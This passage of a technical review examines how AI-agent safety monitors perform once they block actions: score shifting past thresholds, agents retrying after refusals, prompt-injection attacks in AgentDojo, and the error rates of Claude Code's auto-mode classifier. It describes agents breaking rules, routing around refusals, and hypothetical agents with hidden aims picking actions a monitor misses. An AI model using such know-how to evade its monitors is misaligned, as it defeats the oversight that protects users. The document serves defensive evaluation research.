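One difficulty is that false-positive rates and catch rates count errors at a threshold. A tiny change in an action's score can change its loss from 0 to 1, so no finite L works as a bound. Suppose 100 violators all score 0.71 and the threshold is 0.70. If each lowers its score to 0.69, the data have moved by only 0.02, but the catch rate has fallen from 100% to zero. If the violators' scores were instead spread evenly over a range of 0.6, the same shift would lower the catch rate by only about three percentage points. An operator can check a log for this problem by counting the dangerous actions that score just above the threshold. But the check works only for the first round of adaptation,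 because the scores of people who adapt to a threshold tend to end up just below it.

The operator also doesn't know ε before deployment, because ε describes how the data differ between models and a log from one setting can't show that difference. Data from two settings would give only one ratio, which is a lower limit on ε because ε has to cover every pair of models. An operator could guess ε from experience with similar systems, but the bound would then depend on the accuracy of that guess.

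The biggest problem is that the theory assumes the same model always produces the same distribution. When the operator switches on blocking, the monitor's parameters stay the same, so ‖θ′ − θ‖ is zero and the bound implies that the old estimate is exactly right, even though the consequences of the monitor's scores have changed.

One way to make the formula valid in principle is to treat the gate as part of the model. Logging mode is then a gate whose threshold no score can reach, and switching to blocking is a large change in θ. But for a change that large, the bound can easily exceed 1, and it is then uninformative because an error rate can't be off by more than 1.

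Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues' framework fits the situation better because it distinguishes the model that makes an institution's decisions from the model that people see and respond to. They are concerned with deception, such as a bank that publishes a simple credit-scoring model but uses a different one internally. Logging mode also separates the two, though usually without any intent to mislead. The monitor scores people while they respond to a system with no gate. Once the monitor starts blocking, they respond to the gate. The framework's formula can represent both situations, but the log contains data only from the first.

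The basic theory also assumes, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, that the environment always reacts to a model as if it were the first one deployed. But an operator who blocks for a month and then returns to logging mode probably won't see the original behavior again, because attackers will remember what they learned. Some extensions of the theory, including work by Brown and colleagues that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, let the data depend on earlier models.

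### The game between a filter and the people it filters

The distribution map does not explain why the data change. In research on spam filters and admissions decisions, the data change because people want a particular result and will spend effort or money to get it.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a contest between a filter and an attacker. The filter uses naive Bayes, which adds or subtracts points for each feature of a message, and flags the message if the total reaches a threshold. The attacker looks for the changes that would bring the total below the threshold with the least loss to itself, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than the gain from getting the message through.

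Suppose a spam message is 3 points over the filter's threshold. Removing its link would take off 4 points but lose most of the sales. Misspelling two words would take off 2 points each and lose almost no sales, so the spammer will do that instead. A filter designer who knows how each change affects sales can work out which innocent-looking messages might be disguised spam and adjust the filter accordingly. In Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiments, a filter adjusted this way greatly outperformed an ordinary one.

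Dalvi and colleagues also explained that the standard methods for data that drift over time are not enough, because they don't let the drift depend on the filter. The game makes strong assumptions too, namely that each side knows all of the other's costs and payoffs, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice, and that innocent senders never change their messages.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) drops the assumption that innocent senders don't adapt. In its game, one player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, may then change their input, at a cost, before Jury classifies it. Contestant gains 2 by going from rejected (−1) to accepted (+1), and so makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants its decision to match the true class of the original input. In one example, a school learns that children from homes with many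 books do well. If it uses the number of books to decide admissions, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

The best response is simple when the cost of a change is the difference in price between two states, as with the books. Jury decides where it would have set the threshold if nobody adapted, then raises it by as much as a contestant would be willing to move. People who started above the original threshold can reach the new one, and people who started below it can't. For costs of this kind, Hardt and colleagues give efficient algorithms that come close to the best achievable accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

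They tested the approach on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of which were spam. They roughly estimated how hard each of 15 features would be for a spammer to change, treating a web address as hard to drop and the number of words as easy to change. Their classifier beat a standard one even when these estimates were partly wrong and there was little gaming. The posts were real but the gaming was simulated, so the result shows that the method tolerates errors in the estimates, but not that real spammers behave as the simulation assumed.

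Hardt and colleagues also argue that secrecy isn't a robust defense, because outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. They can start learning about a monitor this way once it begins blocking.

### A worked example of score shifting

A hypothetical example shows how this kind of adaptation changes error rates. Suppose violators' scores are spread evenly from 0.4 to 1.0 and the threshold is 0.7. In logging mode, the monitor flags the half of violators who score above 0.7, along with 1% of harmless users.

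Once the operator turns on blocking, the violators learn to lower their scores by 0.1 with little effort, perhaps by rewording a request or splitting it in two. The monitor now catches only the third of them who would originally have scored above 0.8. The operator can catch half of them again by lowering the threshold to 0.6, but if 3% of harmless users score above 0.6, the false-positive rate triples.

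The table adds precision for 100,000 actions, 200 of them by violators.

| Invented figures | Threshold | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging mode | 0.7 | 50% | 1% | 9.1% |
| Blocking, after violators adapt | 0.7 | 33% | 1% | 6.3% |
| Blocking, with a lower threshold | 0.6 | 50% | 3% | 3.2% |

Moving the threshold doesn't undo the adaptation. A catch rate of 50% came with a false-positive rate of 1% in logging mode, and now comes with 3%. The whole ROC curve is worse because only the violators' scores have moved. An operator could still use the old log if they knew the size of the shift, which the log doesn't contain. They would read the catch rate at 0.1 above the planned threshold and the false-positive rate at the threshold itself.

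New data can also mislead. Suppose violators lower their scores only when doing so gets them past the gate, and only as far as necessary. Those who originally scored between 0.7 and 0.8, a sixth of the total, now score just below the 0.7 threshold. If the operator replays this newer log with a threshold of 0.69, the gate appears to catch about 52% of violators, up from 33%, with hardly any extra false positives. But if the operator adopted that threshold, the same people would move to just below 0.69, and the gate would catch 35%.

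Harmless users may adapt too. If they can also lower their scores by 0.1, the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.6 goes back to 1%. The operator's figures would then look the same as they did in logging mode, even though the 2% of harmless users who score between 0.6 and 0.7 would have to change how they work to avoid a block. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that stricter decision boundaries, which designers adopt to resist gaming, benefit the institution at the expense of the people it classifies.

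### Alarms that prevent what they predict

The data can also change because the monitor works. If an alarm leads someone to prevent the harm, the harm never appears in the records, and the alarm looks false.

Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms, 80 of which would lead to harm if no one responded. Staff respond to all 100 and prevent 72 of the 80 harms. Harm then follows only eight alarms, so precision calculated from these outcomes is 8% instead of 80%. If staff had prevented all 80 harms, the calculated precision would be zero.

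Medical researchers know this problem from models that predict which patients will become ill. Lenert and colleagues (2019) observe that the more a model and the treatment that follows improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warn that refitting the model may not be the best response. If a team retrained the monitor above on its own records, the monitor would learn that the 100 flagged situations were mostly safe and stop flagging them. This is a version of the alternation that Perdomo and colleagues found when no stable model exists.

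van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a version of this for a common measure of accuracy, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the bad outcome than to one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. In their setup, a model divides patients into two groups, and doctors who previously treated everyone alike start to treat only the high-risk group. If the treatment lowers the risk in both groups, the AUC always falls after deployment.

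In an invented example, half of the patients are high-risk, with a 40% chance of a heart attack, and the other half have a 10% chance. A model that tells the two groups apart has an AUC of 0.70. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its risk to 10%. Heart attacks fall from 250 to 100 per thousand patients, and the model's AUC falls to 0.50, the same as guessing.

Acting on a model's predictions can also raise its measured accuracy. van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all of its end-stage cancer patients, and now gives it only to those a model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. Fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC goes up. If survival fell from 40% to 20% in the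 untreated group and stayed at 60% in the treated group, the AUC would rise from 0.60 to 0.71. A retry gate could have a similar effect if refusals pushed agents toward riskier routes. More of the flagged episodes would then end in harm, which would make the monitor look more accurate.

They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes. If a monitor gives certain actions an 80% chance of causing harm, and 80% of those actions still cause harm once the gate is on, the gate hasn't prevented any of that harm.

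This affects a monitor mainly when the team labels each action by what happened next, such as a complaint, a loss or an outage. A blocked action can't cause any of these, so a team that records "no harm" for it is mislabeling an outcome it never observed. The problem matters little if reviewers instead label blocked commands by reading them.

Lenert and colleagues recommend including the intervention in the model, so that it predicts the outcome both with and without treatment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a related method that uses the original prediction as an extra input. This method works only if the team recorded the predictions and they varied suitably. A gate that blocks every action above its threshold leaves no unblocked actions in that range to learn from.

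### How realistic the models are

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works and concluded that practitioners lack a straightforward way to judge how strongly a model affects its own data. They offer a framework for rating how strong the effect is and how much it matters. They also distinguish a change in which cases turn up from a change in how a case's features relate to its outcome. With a blocking monitor, retries and disguised requests mainly change which cases turn up, while successful prevention changes how features relate to outcomes. A team that looks only for unusual inputs would miss the effect of prevention.

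Kehrenberg and colleagues sort the available methods by how much a team must know about the distribution map. Simple retraining needs only samples, but it is suited only to finding a stable model. Methods for finding an optimal model usually need a mathematical description of how people will respond, and errors in that description carry over to the result.

There is far more theory than evidence from real deployments. Perdomo and colleagues ran their experiments on real credit records but simulated the applicants' responses with a formula. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the simulated applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly, as the researchers expected from the theorem. Since the formula satisfied the theorem's sensitivity condition by design, the experiment couldn't show whether real applicants' responses satisfy it.

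Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention one test on a deployed system, an early-warning model for school dropout used across Wisconsin. The evaluators reasoned that if the warnings led to effective help, a prediction of dropout should make dropout less likely. A comparable test for a gate would measure whether a flag changes what an agent or user does next.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) gives the most detailed criticism of the assumption that people respond rationally and with full information. If they did, the overall response to a rule would have sudden jumps, which often don't appear in practice. The stable models can also disappear if even a small fraction of people don't respond strategically. The paper proposes a model with noisy responses instead, which leads to less conservative decision rules.

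The score-shifting example makes the same strong assumption, since every violator learns about the threshold and lowers its score by the same amount. If only half of them did so, the catch rate would fall to about 42% rather than 33%. The fall itself is more believable than its size, but the catch rate could even rise if the gate deterred the most skilled violators from trying.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues cite Kabra and Patel's finding that retraining can fail to converge, or settle far from the best model, under simple and realistic changes in the data, especially when samples are small. This is a serious concern for monitors of rare events, because a team may see only a few dangerous actions between versions.

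*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for an equilibrium, where a model no longer needs to change. It argues that every applied model affects its surroundings and that institutions should respond with continuous engagement. The argument is philosophical and offers no method, but it suits blocking monitors that face attackers. The stable models in Perdomo and colleagues' theory depend on a fixed distribution map, and the map changes as attackers find new methods.

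## Experiments with AI agents under a live gate

Researchers can measure how AI agents respond to a gate instead of simulating the response with a formula. They can run the same tasks with the gate off and then on, and compare the results with predictions made from the log. Zhao and colleagues did this for stopping gates and retry gates. Before starting most of their main runs, they fixed the sample, the analysis and the margin within which two harm rates would count as equal.

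The main setting was a sandbox, an isolated computer on which an agent did coding tasks by running shell commands. Its rules forbade network access, file changes and destructive commands outside two working folders, and attempts to gain higher privileges. A fixed program checked every command that ran, and an episode counted as harmful if any of them broke a rule. The agent was Qwen3-14B, Alibaba's open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. A smaller Qwen model scored each command before it ran, and the gate blocked any command that scored above 0.94.

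### Stopping gates

Zhao and colleagues logged 1,000 episodes with no gate, then replayed them under a stopping gate, and the replay predicted harm in 3.9% of episodes. In 1,000 live episodes with the gate on, harm occurred in 3.0%. The live rate was 0.9 percentage points lower than predicted (95% interval, 2.5 points lower to 0.7 points higher), which is within the three-point margin.

Three points is a wide margin for a harm rate below 4%, so it helps that they repeated the test where harm was more common. A stronger agent, Qwen3.5-27B, ran 1,400 tasks with and without the gate. Replay predicted harm in about 23% of episodes, and the live rate was between 22.4% and 22.6%. They also used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where harm means changing a booking against the airline's written rules. Replay predicted 555 harmful episodes out of 1,200, and the live gate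 had 554. The close match is partly luck, since the 90% interval extends about two points either way. The gate lowered harm by only five points here, from 51.2%, so the margin is still large compared with the effect.

These matches are less surprising than they look, because if replay's assumptions hold, its results for a stopping gate must be correct apart from sampling error. The experiments mainly tested whether those assumptions held and whether the software worked as intended.

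The assumption that nothing else changes can easily fail for individual episodes. When Zhao and colleagues fed logged inputs and random seeds back to the same model on the same software, it reproduced all 99 episodes. It reproduced two after they changed the low-level routines that run the model, and one after they changed the numerical precision. A newer model reproduced none. Harm rates are more stable than individual episodes: in both the stronger-agent and airline experiments, outputs varied from run to run but the rates agreed.

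Harm under a stopping gate could also be predicted from logs of longer episodes. In a log of 600 episodes with up to 40 steps each, the predicted harm rate stayed between 4.3% and 6.7% from the 15th step on. It was a range because the outcomes of a few episodes were unknown. For a retry gate, the share of episodes with no intervention fell from 77% after one step to 57% after 40. By then, the harm rates consistent with the log ranged from 4.3% to 47.3%.

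### Retry gates

Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 episodes with the stronger agent, then ran the same tasks live to find out where in such a range the true rate falls. They tested two gates, each of which gave the agent up to two retries. The more lenient gate would have blocked something in 14% of the logged episodes, and the stricter one in 41%.

They compared the live results with three simple predictions from the log.

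| Share of episodes with harm | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by ignoring the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Predicted by treating refusals as stops | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Predicted by deleting blocked actions | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Live | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Treating refusals as stops made both gates look safer than they were. It underestimated harm by 4.3 points for the lenient gate (95% interval 3.6 to 5.1) and by 6.5 points for the strict one (5.8 to 7.2). The lenient gate appeared to lower harm by ten points but actually lowered it by less than six.

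The error always goes in this direction, and its size depends on how often harm follows a refusal. That frequency can be estimated from the published rates and from reruns in which Zhao and colleagues restarted the agent at the point of refusal. Of the episodes that the lenient gate would have interrupted before any harm and with steps remaining, nearly all went on to include harm in logging mode, compared with about a third after a refusal. For the strict gate, the share fell from about 70% to 17%. The refusals therefore prevented most of the harm in these episodes, but stopping the agent would have prevented all of it.

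An error of this size can change a decision. Zhao and colleagues had declared that a gate needed a harm rate of at most 25% and a task success rate of at least 37%. Based on the stop-based prediction, the lenient gate would pass, with a harm rate of 24.5%, and the strict gate would fail, with a task success rate of 33.4%. In the live runs, the lenient gate failed because its harm rate was too high, and the strict gate met both limits.

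However, they made this face-value comparison after seeing the results. The declared rule also requires the 95% confidence bounds to stay within the limits, and the stop-based prediction then approves neither gate. A team that applied the full rule to this flawed prediction would have avoided the unsafe gate but also rejected a good one. Deleting blocked actions led to the right decision on both gates, even though it overestimated harm by more than two points each time. That was probably luck, because neither gate was close enough to a limit for the error to change the decision.

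The gap between predicted and live harm was much smaller with the weaker agent. Over 1,200 tasks in the same sandbox, a retry gate blocked something in 485 logged episodes. Treating each refusal as the end of the episode predicted harm in 2.3% of episodes, and the live rate was 3.0%. In the reruns, fewer than 2% of the episodes that were still harmless at the refusal later included harm. In the airline setting, the predicted rate was 46.3% and the live rate was 49.8%. A stopping gate had lowered harm there by five points, but a retry gate with the same threshold lowered it by about 1.5 points.

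An operator with only a log could not have known which of these cases applied. The weaker agent's log was consistent with any value from 2.3% to 42.2%, and the true value was near the bottom of that range. For the stronger agent under the lenient gate, the range was 24.4% to 34.5%, and the true value was near the middle.

The reruns came much closer to the live harm rate than any of the simple methods did, but the live rate was higher in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. For the lenient and strict gates, the 90% intervals exclude zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap may arise because a restarted agent isn't in exactly the same situation as one that has just been refused. Zhao and colleagues checked that the files matched, but not everything else about the computer's state.

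### What agents try after a refusal

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) recorded what an agent does between a refusal and the end of the episode, which harm rates don't measure, on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Its monitor is a set of rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each proposed action either satisfies the rules or doesn't, so the monitor has no score or threshold. The agent can continue after a refusal, so the rules act as a retry gate.

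Five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, did the tasks under three conditions. The first had no gate. In the second, the agent learned only that a blocked action had not run. In the third, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

| Model | Refusals without reasons (distinct actions) | Refusals with reasons (distinct actions) | Recovered actions, without and with reasons |
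|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 426 (307) | 383 (276) | 5; 5 |
| 2B | 271 (141) | 144 (104) | 8; 13 |
| 4B | 91 (56) | 62 (42) | 9; 12 |
| 9B | 88 (57) | 57 (46) | 9; 8 |
| 27B | 107 (59) | 73 (58) | 3; 10 |
| All | 983 (620) | 719 (526) | 34; 48 |

A recovered action is a refused action that the agent later carried out, after meeting the missing requirement. When refusals came without reasons, the 2B model attempted each refused action about 1.9 times on average, and the 27B model 1.8 times. Across all the models, giving reasons lowered the average from about 1.6 to 1.4.

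This affects how an operator should read a monitor's error rates. The count of refusals is 59% higher than the count of refused actions when error messages give no reasons, and 37% higher when they do. The wording of an error message can therefore change the measured rate even if the rules and tasks stay the same.

After a refusal without reasons, the agent's next attempt at the action was the same call, refused again, in 30% of cases. Giving reasons reduced this to 22%. The agent recovered from 5.5% of refused actions without reasons and 9.1% with them (p = 0.02 for the difference).

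A low recovery rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 refusals by what would have resolved them. In 344 cases, the action should have stayed blocked because it was already done or the rules didn't allow it. In another 534, the agent had called a tool that belonged to the customer. The agent could have resolved 483 of the refusals by completing an earlier step or getting the customer's approval.

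Reasons may also help agents finish their work, but the evidence is weaker. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no gate, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with reasons. The drop from no gate to bare refusals is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the difference between the two kinds of refusal isn't (p = 0.13). The 27B model did worse with reasons, falling from 75.9% to 71.2%. That seems to be chance, because the model solved 43 tasks only with bare refusals, and the gate had refused nothing on 35 of them in the condition with reasons.

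### Did blocking produce more violations?

Sankar and colleagues found 33 rule-breaking actions that took effect in the runs without a gate, and their gate stopped 1,702 actions in the other runs. These figures count different things, so they don't establish that blocking made agents attempt 50 times as many violations.

The 33 actions are only those that ran and changed something, in 1,390 episodes. The 1,702 are everything the gate stopped, in twice as many episodes. They include 72 technical faults, 164 actions stopped only by rules stricter than the benchmark's own, and actions that lacked the customer's consent. The researchers couldn't check for consent afterward in the recordings made without a gate.

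A fairer comparison uses every action that would have failed a rule, whether or not it took effect, and leaves out consent, technical faults and the stricter rules. The table gives the resulting rates per 100 episodes. An action that fails several rules can appear in more than one row.

| Reason for failing a rule | No gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool or badly formed call | 22.4 | 19.8 |
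| Conflict with the current state, such as cancelling a flight that has left | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Missing earlier step | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| Not allowed under any circumstances | 2.9 | 11.3 |

The fiftyfold difference disappears. Two of the rates fell and two rose, and the largest increase was in actions that are forbidden under any circumstances. Retries could explain part of that increase, but each task ran only once per condition, and random variation in the agent and the simulated customer also made the conversations differ. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the change was due to blocking.

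One wrong refusal can also lead to many others. Sankar and colleagues tested the same system on DTap, a set of simulated workplaces that includes a medical application. In the harmless medical episodes, the gate blocked the agent from registering the patient, so most later actions failed because the patient didn't exist. The gate stopped 36,511 actions in these episodes, and task success fell from 45.9% to 0.3%. In logging mode, the registration would have gone through, so those later actions would not have failed for this reason.

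### Harmless work that a gate interrupts

The Qwen models in these experiments are fairly small. *TACT-BENCH* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six larger assistants, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6-SOL and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on retail customer-service tasks. In some episodes, a simulated customer tried to talk the assistant into breaking company policy. In others, the customer made a similar request that the policy allowed.

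They tested two monitors, each with a retry gate that explained its refusals and suggested a permitted next step. Tool-Guard applies fixed checks to the proposed action and the database. Policy-Guard is a language model that also reads the whole conversation. The share of attack episodes that ended badly fell from 39.3% to 30.9% with Tool-Guard and 29.9% with Policy-Guard. An episode ended badly if the assistant took a forbidden action or didn't reach the permitted outcome, so a refusal that interfered with legitimate help could worsen a gate's result.

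The two differed much more on harmless requests. Depending on the assistant, Tool-Guard blocked 0% to 5.9% of the actions that would have changed the database, while Policy-Guard blocked 18.4% to 38.3%. Policy-Guard refused at least once in 15.5% to 40.6% of the harmless episodes.

Not all of these refusals were mistakes. An assistant can mishandle a harmless request, for example by skipping a required identity check, and a monitor should refuse when that happens. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found that Policy-Guard never approved an authorized action in 8.1% of harmless episodes. That is much lower than the share of episodes with a refusal, which suggests that many refusals delayed the work without preventing it. Counting every interrupted episode as a failure would therefore overstate how often the monitor prevented legitimate work.

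Policy-Guard still lowered every assistant's success rate on harmless tasks when results were averaged over the scenarios. The mean drop was 5.9 points, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 92.6% to 84.8%. Tool-Guard raised the success rate for five of the six assistants, by an average of 4.1 points across all six. Without a gate, some assistants used forbidden tools even when the customer's request was legitimate. Tool-Guard eliminated this, and its explanations may have steered assistants toward the correct procedure. In a log, a flag on one of these calls would count as correct, but the log couldn't show that the assistant would go on to do the job properly after a refusal.

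### Attacks that appear only with the gate on

If a refusal can steer an agent toward the right procedure, it might also steer one toward the wrong action. Ray reports some evidence of this from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office software while an attacker tries to divert it with planted text. Ray ran a Qwen agent with 7 billion parameters through 949 episodes with no gate and 949 with each of two gates, which used different Qwen monitors and thresholds.

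| | No gate | Light gate (7B monitor) | Heavy gate (3B monitor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Episodes in which the attack succeeded | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| 95% interval for attack success | 3.6% to 6.3% | 2.2% to 4.5% | 0.2% to 1.1% |
| Task success | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The heavy gate clearly reduced attacks, but it did so by blocking nearly four in five actions. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the heavy gate blocked 85% of actions and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. The light gate did much less damage, but its overall effect on attacks wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09).

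Ray had also tested the monitors on a fixed list of user requests and attack goals, but those results were a poor guide to the live ones. The heavy gate's monitor had an AUC of 0.44 on the Slack items, which is worse than guessing, yet in live runs that gate cut successful Slack attacks from 25 to 3 in 105 episodes. Another monitor, Gemma 2 9B, had an AUC of 0.84 on the Slack items and 0.92 on the banking items, but its gate didn't significantly reduce attacks in either setting at any of the three thresholds Ray tried.

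Part of the explanation is that the heavy gate blocked 60% of all Slack actions, while the Gemma gate blocked 3% at most. The fixed list also contained only five attack goals for Slack, and the monitors judged short instructions from it instead of the agent's actual actions. An operator who used such a list to choose a monitor could still have picked the wrong one.

To look for attacks caused by blocking, Ray reran the three groups of tasks in which attacks had succeeded and compared outcomes episode by episode. Of 389 matched pairs, 34 had an attack that succeeded only without the heavy gate, and 5 had one that succeeded only with it. For the light gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking a flagged action can lead the agent to a different attack.

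That could well happen, but these figures don't prove it, because repeated runs also differed by chance. Ray set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which is supposed to make them choose the most likely output every time. Even so, the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 in the first run to 38 in the rerun, so at least seven of the same 389 episodes changed outcome with no gate involved. Under the heavy gate, the number rose from four to nine, so at least five episodes changed outcome between two runs of the same gate, as many as the attacks attributed to blocking.

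On the travel tasks, successful attacks rose from eight to nine and task success fell from 10.7% to 9.3% under the light gate, but the gate blocked nothing, so blocking did not cause these changes. Sankar and colleagues saw similar variation in DTap. They started both conditions from the same saved state and used the equivalent of zero temperature, but in about one in six pairs the transcripts differed before the gate had intervened.

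Ray could have measured this variation by matching two runs without a gate and counting the attacks that appeared in only one of them. If that number were close to 22, this variation alone could explain the light gate's result. The light gate's 51 mismatched outcomes are well above the minimum of seven, so some may be real effects, but the published figures aren't enough to separate those from chance.

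The evidence for the heavy gate's overall benefit is much stronger, since a split of 34 to 5 would be very unlikely if the gate made no difference. Zhao and colleagues' results don't settle the question either. Harm often followed a refusal, but both of their main retry gates reduced harm overall, and most of the episodes that ended in harm after a refusal might have done so anyway.

### Telling the agent about the gate

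Agents can also react to a gate before it has blocked any of their actions. Zhao and colleagues ran 400 tasks under three conditions with the same random seeds: in logging mode, under a stopping gate the agent didn't know about, and under the same gate announced in the prompt. Replay predicted that the gate would end 152 episodes. It ended 153 when unannounced and 181 when announced.

The announcement therefore raised the rate of stopped episodes by 7.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 12.0. More episodes reached an action that the monitor flagged, although a warning might be expected to make an agent more careful. The extra stops did not measurably reduce harm, which occurred in 10 of the 400 episodes with or without the announcement.

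An earlier test had found no effect. It compared 300 episodes under an announced gate with an existing log of 300 episodes, and Zhao and colleagues decided how to analyze the results only after the test had begun. The null result doesn't contradict the later finding, because with about 40% of episodes stopped and 300 unmatched episodes in each group, a comparison would miss a true seven-point increase more than half the time. Still, the size of the effect is quite uncertain, since the evidence for it is one positive result with an interval that starts at 1.9 points.

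The cause is uncertain too. Any extra text in a prompt can change what a language model does, and the experiment had no version with an unrelated notice of similar length. Zhao and colleagues accept that they can't separate anticipation of the gate from other effects of changing the prompt. This distinction matters less to an operator who wants to predict the number of stopped episodes, because the number predicted from the log was wrong whatever the cause.

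### Honest agents, small models and sandboxes

Zhao and colleagues' agents weren't trying to get past the monitor, so after a refusal they had no particular reason to choose an action it would miss. An agent with a hidden aim might choose such an action. The harm rates measured under these retry gates could therefore be too low for that kind of agent, and they can't be used as an upper limit.

The attackers in the other experiments were also limited. The planted text in Ray's experiment stayed the same whatever the gate did. Hashemi Rad and colleagues' simulated customers adapted to the assistant's replies, but only within a conversation, so they couldn't use what they learned from a refusal in the next one. None of these experiments therefore measures how a monitor performs after months of exposure to the same attackers.

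Most of the agents were also weak by current standards. Ray's agent completed about a quarter of its tasks without a gate, and Zhao and colleagues' 14B agent failed 87% of the tasks in one of its logs. A weak agent may also be bad at finding another route after the gate refuses an action. In the sandbox, harm followed a refusal far more often with the 27B agent than with the 14B one. This fits the idea, but the gates used different scores and thresholds, and two agents are too few to establish a trend. Hashemi Rad and colleagues used stronger assistants but didn't compare a forecast from unblocked episodes with the live results.

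Sandboxes simplify what comes before and after an episode. Zhao and colleagues had one agent start a task and another take over its files. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of these relays, compared with 17.8% when it started the same task from scratch. Even without a gate, tests that start from scratch can therefore give substantially wrong results for agents that inherit unfinished work. The sandbox also had no user who might restart a stopped agent, approve the action by hand or turn the monitor off.

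None of these experiments changed the agent's model, but agents can also adapt through training. A developer might reward a model for actions the monitor allows, or penalize it for those the monitor flags. Training then favors actions that receive low scores, which may be safer actions or dangerous ones the monitor fails to recognize, so flags become rarer either way. Because training changes the model, earlier logs may no longer predict its behavior. To learn whether the model has become safer, the developer needs a measure of harm that was not used in training.

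## Coding-agent monitors that block in daily use

Two monitors that block coding agents are now in wide use. Anthropic released auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team plans in August. OpenAI released Auto-review for its agent, Codex, in April. Each approves or refuses risky actions in place of the user, and each works as a retry gate, because the agent can continue after a refusal. Both companies measured their published error rates on recorded or synthetic actions, so the rates are weak evidence of what happens after a refusal.

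### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something.

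The classifier starts with a quick filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to lean toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. This second stage can only release flagged actions, so it lowers the false-positive rate and raises the miss rate.

| | Harmless employee actions blocked (10,000 actions) | Real dangerous actions missed (52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (1,000) |
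|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning clears about 95% of the filter's false flags, but it also releases about one in nine of the dangerous actions the filter caught.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode hands over to a person. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends instead.

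How often harmless work triggers the three-in-a-row rule depends almost entirely on retries. If every check had an independent 0.4% chance of a false flag, the chance of three given checks in a row all being false flags would be about 1 in 16 million. Now keep the 0.4% rate for first attempts, but assume the agent always retries and the monitor flags 60% of retries, as in the invented example at the start. More than a third of false refusals would then lead to a handover, or about one handover for every 700 harmless actions.

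### What auto mode's error rates measure

The 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. If the calls were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the calls were harmless, or whether they include the file reads and edits that the classifier never checks in normal use. If half the calls were such reads and edits, and none of those were flagged, the rate per checked action would be 0.8%. Anthropic also doesn't report whether auto mode was already refusing actions when the employees made these calls. If it wasn't, the sample contains no retries after a refusal.

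The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. The set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may tend to miss those too. Anthropic also used this set to tune the quick filter and to help decide what the classifier should read, so the miss rate on fresh cases could be higher.

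In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the work's history.

The 5.7% has a much narrower interval, about 4.4% to 7.3%, but it covers only one kind of harm. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data somewhere it shouldn't go. A large synthetic set like this can show whether one version of a classifier is better than another, but it can't replace a larger set of real mistakes.

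These figures don't give the precision of auto mode's refusals, because Anthropic doesn't publish a base rate. If one checked action in 1,000 were dangerous, a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% would give a precision of about 17%. If one in 100 were dangerous, precision would be about 68%.

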